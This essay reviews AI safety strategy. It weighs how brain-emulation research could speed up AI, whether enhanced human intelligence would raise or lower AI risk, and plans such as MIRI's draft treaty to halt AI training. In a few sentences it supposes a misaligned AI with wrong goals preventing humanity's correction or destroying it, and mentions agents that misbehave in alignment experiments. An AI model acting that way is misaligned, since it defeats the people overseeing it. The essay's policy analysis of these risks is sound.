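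A project that tried to copy a brain without understanding it would still have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, compare its models with living tissue and find out why the models failed. Each step would teach the researchers something about how brains work, and AI companies are well placed to turn such knowledge into products. Because some parts of the brain are much harder to measure than others, a project is likely to get stuck after it has learned enough to improve AI but before it can reproduce a person. By the essay's estimate, solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problems would do harm, and only solving nearly all of them would do good.

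Machine learning could fill some of the gaps, but the essay's author thinks this would make the emulation less human. Suppose modellers can't work out how neurons change over several hours, so they train an artificial learning rule until the emulation performs well. The emulation might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge. It would be more capable than an unfinished copy, but the training would have rewarded competence rather than similarity to the person's character, because competence is easier to measure.

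The essay rejects two ways to avoid these dangers: developing emulation in secret and leaving out long-term learning. A secret project would need many specialists for many years, and people who left would take their knowledge with them. An emulation without long-term learning would reveal less about the brain, but it would be only about as useful as existing language models.

The essay allows for exceptions. If another group had already discovered the brain's most powerful algorithms but had not yet built a dangerous AI, an emulation project would reveal little new, and racing to finish it might be worthwhile. Its author also admits that they are not an expert in neuroscience and formed these opinions recently.

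The description of how research proceeds is convincing, and it answers Koene and Sandberg well, since scientists have a worm's complete wiring diagram but still can't simulate it properly without learning more about its neurons. The step from partial knowledge to dangerous AI is weaker. The essay accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience not having progressed very far yet. That may be true, but it means the argument relies on a future change for which there is little evidence.

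### Choosing research that spills over less

Some brain research may help emulation, or safety, much more than it helps AI. Salamon identified three inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. She expected the third to be the bottleneck and suggested funding it, but all three also speed up brain-like AI, and she was unsure whether emulation or brain-like AI would benefit more. Imaging looks safer than the study of how neurons compute, because a wiring map doesn't show how to run the network. But imaging could still help AI developers, who could train artificial networks to imitate recorded brain activity. Scientists would collect such recordings for many years before the first human emulation.

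Eth proposed nanoscale neural probes that would record activity inside the synapses of a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that scans of dead tissue, combined with experiments on neurons, would be enough for emulation. Developers of brain-inspired AI could do without the probes by replacing any poorly understood part with a different algorithm.

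The probes would also make brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive before designed AI. Eth thinks this matters less, because emulation and brain-inspired AI would probably arrive close together, while designed AI could arrive much earlier or later than both. Suppose that without the probes, brain-inspired AI would arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2062. If the probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation would arrive in 2056 and brain-inspired AI in 2057. Designed AI would still come first if it was due in 2040, and last if it was due in 2080.

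The reasoning is sound if probes do help emulation more. But nobody has built probes that can do all this, and Eth warns that brain-inspired AI becomes more likely if neuroscience advances much faster than probe technology. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues describes an alternative, which is to infer what neurons do from their structure. That requires the kind of general knowledge that AI developers might be able to use.

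Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, proposes instead to map the parts of the brain that produce motives. He agrees that emulation before AGI would be desirable but considers it unrealistic, because the work would reveal how the brain thinks along the way. He hopes nobody works out the cortex, where most learning and reasoning take place, until later. But he favours mapping the brain's wiring, which he expects to reveal more about its system of rewards and drives than about how it learns.

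In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes describes the cortex as running one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which laboratories can study in small samples, so a map of the whole brain would add little. Human drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterise only about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map would not show which group produces compassion, but it could help scientists choose which groups to study first.

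In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for studying these deep structures, which existing maps leave out. Companies now train language models partly by having people approve or reject their answers. Marblestone and Payne think this changes the models' outward behaviour but seems to leave their internal drives untouched. Knowing how the brain generates rewards might help engineers design better rewards for AI.

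The essay's author replied that Byrnes's work on reward is probably safe but also unlikely to solve alignment, because it avoids the question of how intelligence works. The author also distrusts anyone who offers to accelerate AI slightly in exchange for a large gain in safety, since earlier attempts turned out badly. Byrnes answered that the safety gain required for such an exchange should be large but not infinite, and that people have to judge each project on its merits.

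Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can delay AI for long. Byrnes thinks a very long delay is extremely unlikely and wants alignment research to start now. The essay argues that treaties and social pressure could delay AI considerably, so any acceleration looks more harmful. Byrnes's plan also depends on how future AI learns. A map of human drives would be most useful for an AI that learns from rewards roughly as a brain does, and less useful for today's language models, which learn mainly from text.

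### An estimate of one day

The rough 2026 analysis that priced an emulation at $40,000 an hour also puts a number on the spillover. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 percent of what the world spends in a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The money would therefore advance AI by:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Less favourable assumptions raise this to about four days, and more favourable ones reduce it to a few hours.

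The 3 percent is a judgement based on the history of deep learning. According to the analysis, neuroscience strongly influenced two major innovations, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. It weakly influenced several others, including the attention mechanism that language models use, and had no influence on the transformer architecture, diffusion models or training models on human feedback. By this count, neuroscience contributed perhaps 5 percent of progress over the past 15 years and almost nothing in the past five.

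A small average effect can include a small chance of a large one. For example, an average acceleration of one day could come entirely from about a 1 in 1,800 chance of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. Grants for research directly on the brain's learning rules might also affect AI more than the average neuroscience grant does. The estimate is therefore better evidence that ordinary spillover is small than that a breakthrough is impossible.

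The benefit could be just as small. The same analysis estimates that $100 million would bring emulation forward by only three to nine days, on the expectation that AGI will arrive first and do most of the remaining work. If so, the money would almost never change which arrives first. If each year of acceleration raised the risk from designed AI by three percentage points, one day would raise it by about 0.008 points. To offset this, the money would have to change the order in about one case in 400, given the earlier figure of a 3.4-point reduction in risk when a push succeeds.

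### Does AI still need the brain?

The success of language models has weakened Bostrom's first argument. When he wrote, brain-inspired AI seemed a plausible first route to human-level intelligence. Designed AI has since moved far ahead with very little help from brain data, so a partial understanding of the brain is now much less likely to help brain-inspired AI reach that level first.

Much of the help now flows from AI to brain research. Jain and Lichtman (2026) review two decades of progress in mapping neural connections and argue that AI will drive much of what comes next. They expect it to build predictive models of neural circuits and even to change what scientists mean by understanding the brain. Google's proofreading system PATHFINDER is one example of this help. If the pattern continues, AI will advance emulation more than emulation research advances AI, and AGI may be what eventually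 produces emulations. Salamon also suggested that a partly controlled AGI could create emulations, which would then help build more advanced AI.

Investors are still funding brain-inspired AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish, which develops AI inspired by the human brain, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth coming from Bezos. The company wants to build models that need much less power than language models, and claims that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. One of its neuroscientists wants to find the brain's core algorithm by collecting data at several scales, which is very close to the work that critics of emulation fear.

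The $500 million is more than ten times what emulation research receives in a year, but well under 1 percent of annual spending on AI. It shows that investors think AI developers can still learn from the brain, though the investors could be wrong. A small emulation project also matters less as a source of spillover now that Flourish, which has much more money, is deliberately looking for the same knowledge.

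Spillover from brain research into AI remains most worrying if progress on designed AI stalls, which is also when emulation has its best chance of coming first. Companies would then have the strongest reason to study the brain to find what their systems lacked, and plenty of computing power to apply what they found. The chance of getting brain-inspired AI instead of an emulation would therefore be higher than AI's recent success suggests, and could well exceed 23 percent, the level at which a push for emulation stops helping.

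## Would smarter people lower the risk from AI?

Enhanced people could change how society handles AI even if none of them came close to being a superintelligence. They might solve alignment or persuade governments to stop dangerous projects. They might also help build a dangerous AI sooner, because AI companies would want to hire them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that enhancement would lower the risk from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he lists every reason he can think of that it might raise the risk. He considers strong enhancement and assumes that anyone who wants it can have it, because he thinks reserving it for people of good character would be impractical and ethically fraught. He also assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless someone solves alignment first, and that alignment is extremely hard. Anyone who finds those assumptions too gloomy would expect enhancement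 to have less effect on the risk, whether it raises or lowers it.

### Why more brainpower might help

Benson-Tilsen mainly argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, he thinks an AI that wreaks havoc is much easier to make than one that benefits humanity. If so, extra intelligence helps people who want a good outcome more than people who just want a big effect.

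Intelligence matters more for building a safe AGI than for building just any AGI, partly because developers can't rely as much on trial and error. They can fail many times at building any kind of AGI and learn from each failure, but they may get only one attempt at a safe one, because a powerful AI with the wrong goals could prevent a second. They would then need foresight in place of testing, and foresight depends more on intelligence. The argument is weaker if AI keeps improving in steps that people can observe, since developers can then practise on less dangerous systems.

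Enhancement could also weaken the motive for building AGI. People want AGI partly because it might provide things like cures for diseases and cheap energy. If millions of very able people were already providing these, the public would have less reason to accept the risks of AGI. Benson-Tilsen adds that a richer society can spend more on monitoring research and negotiating treaties. But a company that fears its rivals, or a government that fears another country, would still have a motive to build AGI.

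Benson-Tilsen's last main argument is that brighter AI researchers would see the danger. Most people would recoil from a needle that had just been in an HIV-positive patient, because they understand infection well enough to feel threatened by a virus they can't see. He expects very intelligent researchers to feel the same way about AGI. He admits that clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Researchers might also become discouraged if many people who were clearly more capable and better informed told them to stop. But seeing the danger may not be enough, since the AI companies whose heads called for slower development in 2026 kept releasing models.

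The gain may also need to be very large. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen says that safe AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that people now alive cannot solve in the few decades available. His goal is to create many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. A gain of 50 points would be enough only for someone who would otherwise have had an IQ of at least 155. MIRI similarly suggested in 2013 that, apart from emulation, iterated embryo selection might be the only enhancement strong enough to substantially improve the odds of safe AI arriving first.

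### What the reversal test can prove

Benson-Tilsen also argues briefly that raising people's intelligence would probably reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. He reasons that lowering intelligence would not reduce this risk, and that the present level is unlikely to be the best possible one. He says this is not a proof.

The argument applies a test from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) for detecting status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. The paper cites a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and 58 percent of those with less reliable service chose to keep theirs. Fewer than 6 percent of either group chose the other group's combination.

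The test applies to someone who thinks that changing a parameter, such as average intelligence, in one direction would have bad overall consequences. If they think a change in the opposite direction would be bad too, they have "to explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord reason that a parameter with many possible values has few local optima, values where a small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if human intelligence were at one today.

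The test therefore shifts the burden of proof but does not show that a change would be good. A critic can meet that burden by giving a good reason against the change, as Bostrom and Ord do for average height. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present size, so making everyone four inches taller would bring costs and no obvious benefit.

A critic can also pass the test by preferring that people be less intelligent, which is easier to do for AI risk than for most questions. A less intelligent humanity would presumably take longer to build AGI, so a critic could consistently believe that lower intelligence would reduce the risk from AI, even if it would be terrible for medicine and much else. The first line of Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore less obvious when AI is the only risk considered.

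Bostrom and Ord also note that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The test is therefore more useful for judging a gain of 5 IQ points than a gain of 50.

Bostrom and Ord offer a second version, the double reversal test, to account for the drawbacks of the transition itself. In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and a safe gene therapy permanently raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will gradually become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if there had been no poison.

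The thought experiment is persuasive about ordinary transition problems, such as rewriting school curricula, which society deals with once in return for a permanent benefit. AI may be an exception. Benson-Tilsen points out that the institutions that control dangerous technologies have adapted to people as they are, and that a fast change could disrupt them. If someone built a lethal AGI during the disruption, society would never get the permanent benefit.

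### Where the extra talent would go

Benson-Tilsen gives a long list of dangers in the second essay but does not rank them. He says he disagrees with many of them as stated but that some "give me some real pause", without saying which.

He gives most detail on the worry that AI capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, would absorb new talent more easily than alignment research. A capabilities researcher can run an experiment and see whether the system improves. Many people can work on separate ideas at once, and a new training method may combine well with many existing designs. Alignment researchers cannot yet study the AGI that worries them most. Much of their progress is learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and newcomers have to learn this too before they can contribute. They also need patience and a willingness to find flaws in their own ideas, which depend less on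 IQ. However, alignment researchers can now experiment on AI agents that sometimes misbehave, so they have more to work with than this description suggests.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment benefits mainly from extremely able people, while capabilities research also benefits from moderately able ones. Enhancement could still favor alignment, because raising a group's average increases the number of extremely able people by a larger proportion than the number of moderately able ones. Suppose a million people have normally distributed IQs averaging 100, and each gains 30 points. The number above 130 would rise 22-fold, from about 23,000 to 500,000. The expected number above 175 would rise more than 4,000-fold, from 0.3 to about 1,350. Those 1,350 people might not choose alignment, however, since AI companies offer money and status.

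Some might do neither and pursue new theories of intelligence on their own. Benson-Tilsen thinks this "blue-sky" research would speed up most, because it depends more on difficult ideas than on money. It would also be the hardest kind to regulate, because inspectors can find a large data centre but not a few brilliant people with ordinary computers.

Greater intelligence would help less with regulation. Someone has to explain the danger to the public, and politicians need time to accept it and negotiate. Most of the people involved would be unenhanced adults. Benson-Tilsen fears that, past some threshold, researchers could evade the rules, much as people evade taxes or copy films illegally.

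Society might also have less influence over enhanced people. Teachers, friends and courts are used to the present range of ability and might struggle to notice when a far more intelligent person was lying or overconfident. The first users could also be unusual. Parents who defied an international taboo on enhancement might bring up their children to defy taboos on AI. If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they could all make the same mistakes and have enough prestige to persuade everyone else.

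In the first essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that widely available enhancement would help the majority restrain a reckless few. This is plausible once many people are enhanced, but enhancement would probably spread slowly, so the early years could be the most dangerous.

An enhancement programme could do some harm even before the first enhanced children grew up. Countries that quarrelled over enhancement might find it harder to agree on AI. A government whose rival refused to share the technology might rush to build AGI instead, and AI developers might hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them. This rush could begin as soon as a programme looked credible, about 20 years before the first enhanced children could help.

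Benson-Tilsen's general reply is that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, correcting this is a hard problem that needs more brainpower. He may be right in the long run, but the same people could do the damage before anyone solved it.

### Able people who already ignore the danger

A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* objected that almost none of the world's many very intelligent people work on AI risk. The reader estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145. After someone pointed out that this figure wrongly applied test norms from rich countries to the whole world, the reader gave new estimates ranging from 1 million to 7.5 million. The objection holds for any of these numbers. Ten years ago, one could say that these people had never thought about AI. That explanation is no longer plausible, so the reader concluded that strategic competence, the ability to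 recognise what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

The reply in the discussion was that strategic competence, like wisdom, solving deep philosophical problems and organising large groups, is a rare ability that requires high intelligence and some other traits nobody has identified. A person who has those traits can achieve much more with a higher IQ. Intelligence and hard work can make up for a lack of them, but only inefficiently and with the right ideas to learn from.

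This answer preserves the case for enhancement but makes enhancement less efficient. If one person in a thousand has the other traits, regardless of IQ, raising a million people above an IQ of 145 would produce about 1,000 good strategists. The other 999,000 would be very able but lack strategic judgement, and AI companies would be glad to employ many of them. Upbringing and education would matter a great deal, as conceded in the answer.

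The objection may also rest too heavily on what people do. A brilliant biologist who ignores AI may think others are better placed to work on it, or may disagree about the risk. But if the most able people disagree about the risk today, enhancement might produce more disagreement rather than consensus.

Benson-Tilsen illustrates a related fear with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Genetic methods could similarly raise intelligence without wisdom, because researchers can measure IQ fairly easily but have no comparable test of wisdom to select for.

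### Intelligence without better morals

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that raising intelligence without improving moral character could put humanity in greater danger. Harris (2010) summarizes their argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* before criticizing it. On their view, causing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good. Scientific progress, which enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups kill millions of people, and in a population of billions, a few people will want to do so. Nobody can yet improve human morals enough to prevent this, so faster science is in one respect a change for the worse. Persson and Savulescu did not call for a ban on cognitive enhancement, but they wanted research into moral enhancement to accompany it.

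A rough calculation shows why the small minority matters. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a massive scale if able to, and that doing so takes an IQ of at least 145. In a world of 8 billion people with an average IQ of 100, about 11 people would be both willing and able. If everyone gained 30 points, about 1,300 would be. The number of people able to stop them would grow by the same factor, but they would have to stop every attempt.

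Harris disputes the first step. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people within minutes, and that one can almost never save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies that a passenger on a flight to Detroit in 2009 overpowered a man with a bomb and probably saved all 290 people on board. But the passenger could save them only because someone else had put them in danger and he happened to be on the same plane, whereas the bomber chose the time and place.

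Harris is more convincing when he argues that better thinking can improve morals. Racial prejudice, for example, usually rests on false beliefs that education and reasoning can correct. He also doubts that a drug or gene could remove harmful hostility without weakening the aversion people ought to feel towards torturers. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, he regards cognitive enhancement as the best defence against disaster.

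Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply to a critic in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that cognitive enhancement is not enough by itself. They think traditional moral education is probably inadequate too, now that people can wipe out life on Earth. Another critic, Fenton, points out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that moral enhancement may depend on the faster science that Persson and Savulescu fear.

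Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that it is easier to do harm than good. They draw opposite conclusions about making people smarter because they expect different people to cause the harm. A terrorist who understands biology better is more dangerous, but an AI developer who understands alignment better has a reason to stop, because a misaligned AI would kill the developer too. Persson and Savulescu's argument is therefore stronger for deliberate misuse of AI than for accidents.

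### If alignment and capabilities speed up equally

A safe AGI needs most of the capabilities research that an unsafe one needs, and alignment research as well. *Differential intellectual progress*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, uses this to argue that bringing AGI closer increases the risk unless work on safety keeps pace. Benson-Tilsen adds that even an equal boost to capabilities and alignment research would leave alignment behind.

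Suppose, using invented figures, that at today's pace AGI would take 40 years and alignment 60. Enhanced adults start work in year 30, when capabilities research has 10 years left and alignment 30, and they double the speed of both:

AGI: 30 + 10 ÷ 2 = year 35

alignment: 30 + 30 ÷ 2 = year 45

AGI still comes before alignment is solved, and it comes five years sooner. The only improvement is that the gap between the two shrinks from 20 years to 10, so AGI wouldn't have to be delayed as long for alignment to catch up.

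A slower process could lose its lead over AGI altogether. If governments were going to ban AGI in year 38 and enhancement didn't speed them up, enhanced researchers would move AGI's arrival from year 40, two years after the ban, to year 35, three years before it.

For alignment to finish first, enhancement has to speed it up more than it speeds up capabilities:

alignment speed-up ÷ capabilities speed-up > alignment work left ÷ capabilities work left

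The longer the enhanced researchers take to arrive, the larger this advantage has to be.

| Year in which enhanced researchers start | Capabilities work left | Alignment work left | Advantage that alignment needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years | 60 years | more than 1.5 times |
| 20 | 20 years | 40 years | more than 2 times |
| 30 | 10 years | 30 years | more than 3 times |
| 35 | 5 years | 25 years | more than 5 times |

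Alignment could gain such an advantage even if most enhanced people joined AI companies, because each recruit speeds up a small field by a larger percentage. For example, 1,000 enhanced newcomers, each doing the work of ten researchers, might join a world with 50,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 alignment researchers. If the newcomers divided themselves as today's researchers do, about 2 percent would choose alignment and both fields would speed up equally. If 10 percent chose it, alignment would go twice as fast and capabilities 18 percent faster, giving alignment a relative advantage of a factor of 1.7. To reach the factor of three needed in year 30, about a quarter of the newcomers would have to choose alignment.

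Benson-Tilsen suspects that alignment problems have to be solved one after another. If so, the required share would be higher, because extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for earlier problems to be solved. The share would be lower if the newcomers persuaded capabilities researchers to quit. If 10 percent of the newcomers worked on alignment and half of the 50,000 existing capabilities researchers quit, the advantage would rise from 1.7 to 2.9, almost enough for alignment to finish first.

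## What safety planners could do: prepare for AI, pause it, or hedge

People who want to reduce catastrophic risk could put nearly all their effort into preparing for designed AI, try to halt AI until smarter people have solved alignment, or fund enhancement or emulation as a hedge in case AI develops slowly. A government or donor can mix these plans, but each makes sense only under certain assumptions about how soon superintelligent AI could arrive.

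### Putting nearly everything into AI

In most forecasts, designed AI leads to superintelligence before any other route does, which is a reason to concentrate safety planning on it. That focus could still be sensible if the forecasts are wrong, provided the slower routes give planners enough warning to change course.

Most routes to an enhanced human mind would give planners warning. Governments that learned of the first strongly enhanced births would have nearly two decades to prepare. A state could keep its programme secret only by also hiding the children and their schooling. Brain implants go through years of trials. A team that wanted to scan a human brain within a year would need about 16,000 microscopes, and manufacturers make only a few hundred of the relevant kinds a year.

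A method that worked in adults would give much less warning, perhaps only the few years between a successful trial and wide use. Emulation could also arrive within about a year if an AGI did the work, but planners would already be dealing with AGI by then, so they would have been right to concentrate on AI.

How much harm a wrong forecast does depends on whether planners see enhanced people as a danger or a help. Planners can safely wait for the first signs of enhancement if they see a danger, but waiting would delay any help. On Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's timing, a programme that started now would produce its first twenty-year-olds between about 2052 and 2057. If donors waited until 2040 to see whether AI had stalled, those dates would slip to between 2066 and 2071, and no amount of money could make up the delay.

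Planners who concentrate on AI also have to decide what to do about it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or the world could ban it. If powerful AI did arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

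Each possibility calls for different work. Someone who expects scientific barriers needs to do very little. Someone who relies on AI's goals should create conditions in which AI is content to coexist with people. Someone who relies on detection should try very hard to prevent accidents, while supporters of a ban should be ready to use any accident to win political support. Preventing accidents conflicts to some extent with seeking a ban, because it leaves supporters fewer chances to win that support.

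### Halting AI until people are smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they suggest using the halt to enhance human intelligence. They compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge from an exciting mistake. They argue that more intelligent researchers might recognize such a mistake before an experiment killed everyone.

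Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement could work only if AI development halted, because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment. They also call it very uncertain and want humanity to explore several other options. They add that people who dislike enhancement can still support the halt and argue about the rest later.

Some proponents of human enhancement admit that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power. As safeguards, they propose choosing people who are visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* invites funders, biologists and policymakers to help start the work.

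The research institute MIRI has drafted an agreement that would put a halt into practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present the full version, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains its fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The limits depend on how many calculations developers use to train a model:

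- Above 10²² calculations, developers would have to report the training run and let inspectors monitor it.
- Above 10²³, the agreement would ban further training of an existing model.
- Above 10²⁴, it would ban all training.

For comparison, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ calculations by 2025.

Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a cluster of 16 would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the threshold for the total ban. Small groups could therefore keep their computers but couldn't train a powerful model quickly.

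The agreement would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. It would permit narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis. Signatories could demand inspections at short notice, impose sanctions on violators and, as a last resort, attack a facility developing superintelligence.

MIRI wants governments to use the extra time to coordinate better, make infrastructure more resilient and research safe designs. Its summary does not mention enhancement, so a government could adopt the halt without the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* has its own version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its writers offer it as an illustration because they are not experts in international law.

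### How long a halt could last

A halt that began now would have to last about 25 years for the first strongly enhanced children to reach adulthood, even on a near-best-case schedule. If its chance of collapsing is p each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 25 years:

0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47

0.90²⁵ ≈ 0.07

If the halt has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 47 percent chance of lasting the necessary 25 years. If the yearly risk is 10 percent, that chance falls to 7 percent. If the enhanced adults then needed another 15 years for training and research, the halt would have to last 40 years.

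| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 2 years | 10 years | 25 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 78% | 67% |
| 3% | 94% | 74% | 47% | 30% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 7% | 1% |

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for much less, a slowdown that would add perhaps a year or two. Even a fragile agreement would probably last that long. Companies could use the time to test and secure their models, but it would be far too short for an enhanced child to grow up.

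Nobody knows how likely a ban on superintelligence is to collapse, and nuclear treaties are an imperfect guide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of MIRI's models for the ban, has been in force since 1970, but four countries with nuclear weapons are outside it. The world has survived those exceptions, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it might not survive even one country or company ignoring the ban.

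Better algorithms would also weaken a halt over time. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, the limit on training compute would have to fall tenfold about every two years to keep models at the same level. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 20 percent a year, one tenfold cut would last more than 12 years. A lasting halt therefore depends at least as much on controlling research as on counting chips, and research is harder to inspect.

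The treaty also allows a country to withdraw after 12 months' notice. During that year, the other parties could try to remove its ability to build superintelligence. The country would be obliged to cooperate, but a powerful one might refuse.

### How a halt could backfire

*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a forum post about the book, gives three ways a ban might increase the danger. The ban could stop careful companies and let a secret laboratory win. Companies that saw a ban coming might race to finish before it took effect. And restrictions on publishing could slow safety research, much of which overlaps with work that makes AI more powerful.

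One commenter replied that secret projects are probably more likely today, when few controls exist. A good ban would deprive such a project of chips and staff, making it less likely to start, although a poor ban might make it more likely to win. Companies threatened with a ban might also become more careful, hoping to show that they can regulate themselves. Safety researchers could continue their work under secrecy rules, as weapons scientists do.

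Much of the disagreement is about how many chips a superintelligence would need. If it takes an enormous data centre, inspectors have a good chance of finding it. If a small team could build one with ordinary computers and a new idea, a ban on large data centres would mostly stop law-abiding developers. Today's leading models need huge amounts of hardware, so a ban is more promising now than it would be after a major advance in efficiency.

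Enforcement has drawbacks too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* separates the direct effects of a rule from the effects of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine stops some people from getting the drug, but it has also led to violent police raids and powerful cartels. Chip inspectors would deal mainly with a few manufacturers and data centres, so the burden on ordinary people could stay low. Controlling research could be much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to monitor what scientists write and tell one another.

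Instead of signing a treaty, some governments might prefer to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's study of government strategies, examines how likely and how stable such a "Threat of Sabotage" regime would be. The regime would need less trust than a treaty, but a mistaken accusation could start a war.

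### A decade instead of a generation

The AI Futures Project proposes something between Amodei's slowdown and a generation-long halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and wants to delay it until 2040. Under its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China would reach a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion.

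AI would keep improving under this plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The group would use the decade to solve alignment and spread the benefits and power of AI widely, while keeping its decisions reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group is not against growth but thinks people have to avoid the risks to enjoy it.

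According to a comment under *AI 2040*, the planners expect any slowdown treaty to fail eventually, so they want alignment research to get ahead before then. Another commenter objected to the plan's demand that AI research be completely public, because anyone could use a discovery that made dangerous AI cheaper. That commenter would restrict the spread of research and punish leakers.

If an agreement had a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 30 percent chance of lasting 40. But children conceived at the start of a ten-year agreement would be only about nine when it ended. A ten-year slowdown can therefore help today's researchers, and perhaps adults enhanced by some new method, but not a new generation.

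### Copying trusted people in a crisis

Some people propose emulation as a way to get trusted help quickly. If a dangerous AI seemed close, a government could scan a few people it trusted, run many copies of them at high speed, and have the copies work on alignment or supervise AI.

The main difficulty is timing. Emulation is probably decades away without an AGI's help, and even with that help it would take a year or more, which is too long for most crises. The plan therefore needs an unusual sequence in which companies build an AGI that could speed up emulation, and governments then stop AI from improving while the AGI does the work.

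Such a halt would at least free some chips. With half the world's supply, governments could run about 1,000 copies at five times human speed, which would do the work of 5,000 people. But hiring 5,000 living researchers would cost about a fortieth as much, and they could start immediately and use AI assistants.

Testing would add further delay. Watching a copy for a year of its own time, long enough to notice gradual changes in character, would take 2.4 months at that speed.

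A few emulations might still be useful for a task that required a human mind, such as holding a veto over an AI's decisions. Living people can usually do this too. An emulation would be better only if the decisions came too fast for them, and one running at five times human speed would not help much. Researchers would not need an emulation to learn what humans value either, because they can interview living people and study what they have written.

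### What a hedge would buy

The rough 2026 analysis of emulation costs also estimates what $100 million spent before AGI would achieve. In the most favourable case, where governments halt AI after the first AGI and an emulation then takes 12 months to build, the money would save about 0.3 months, or nine days. That would matter only if the halt collapsed just before the emulation would otherwise have been ready.

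Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the project takes T months and the money saves Δ months. The increase in the chance of finishing in time is approximately:

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

A very sturdy halt would outlast the project anyway, and a very fragile one would collapse long before the end. The benefit is greatest in between, when h = 1/T, so that the halt lasts 12 months on average:

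0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.009

At best, then, $100 million raises the chance of finishing in time by about 0.9 percentage points. The analysis uses 0.3 points as a more realistic figure. It then gives a 1 percent chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees on a halt, and assumes that having them in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

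The money would therefore avert catastrophe in about three cases in a million. By the same method, $10 million would avert it in 1.5 cases in a million and $1 billion in five. A small grant is much better value than a large one, because the first researchers do the most useful preparation and an AGI would later replace most of the work.

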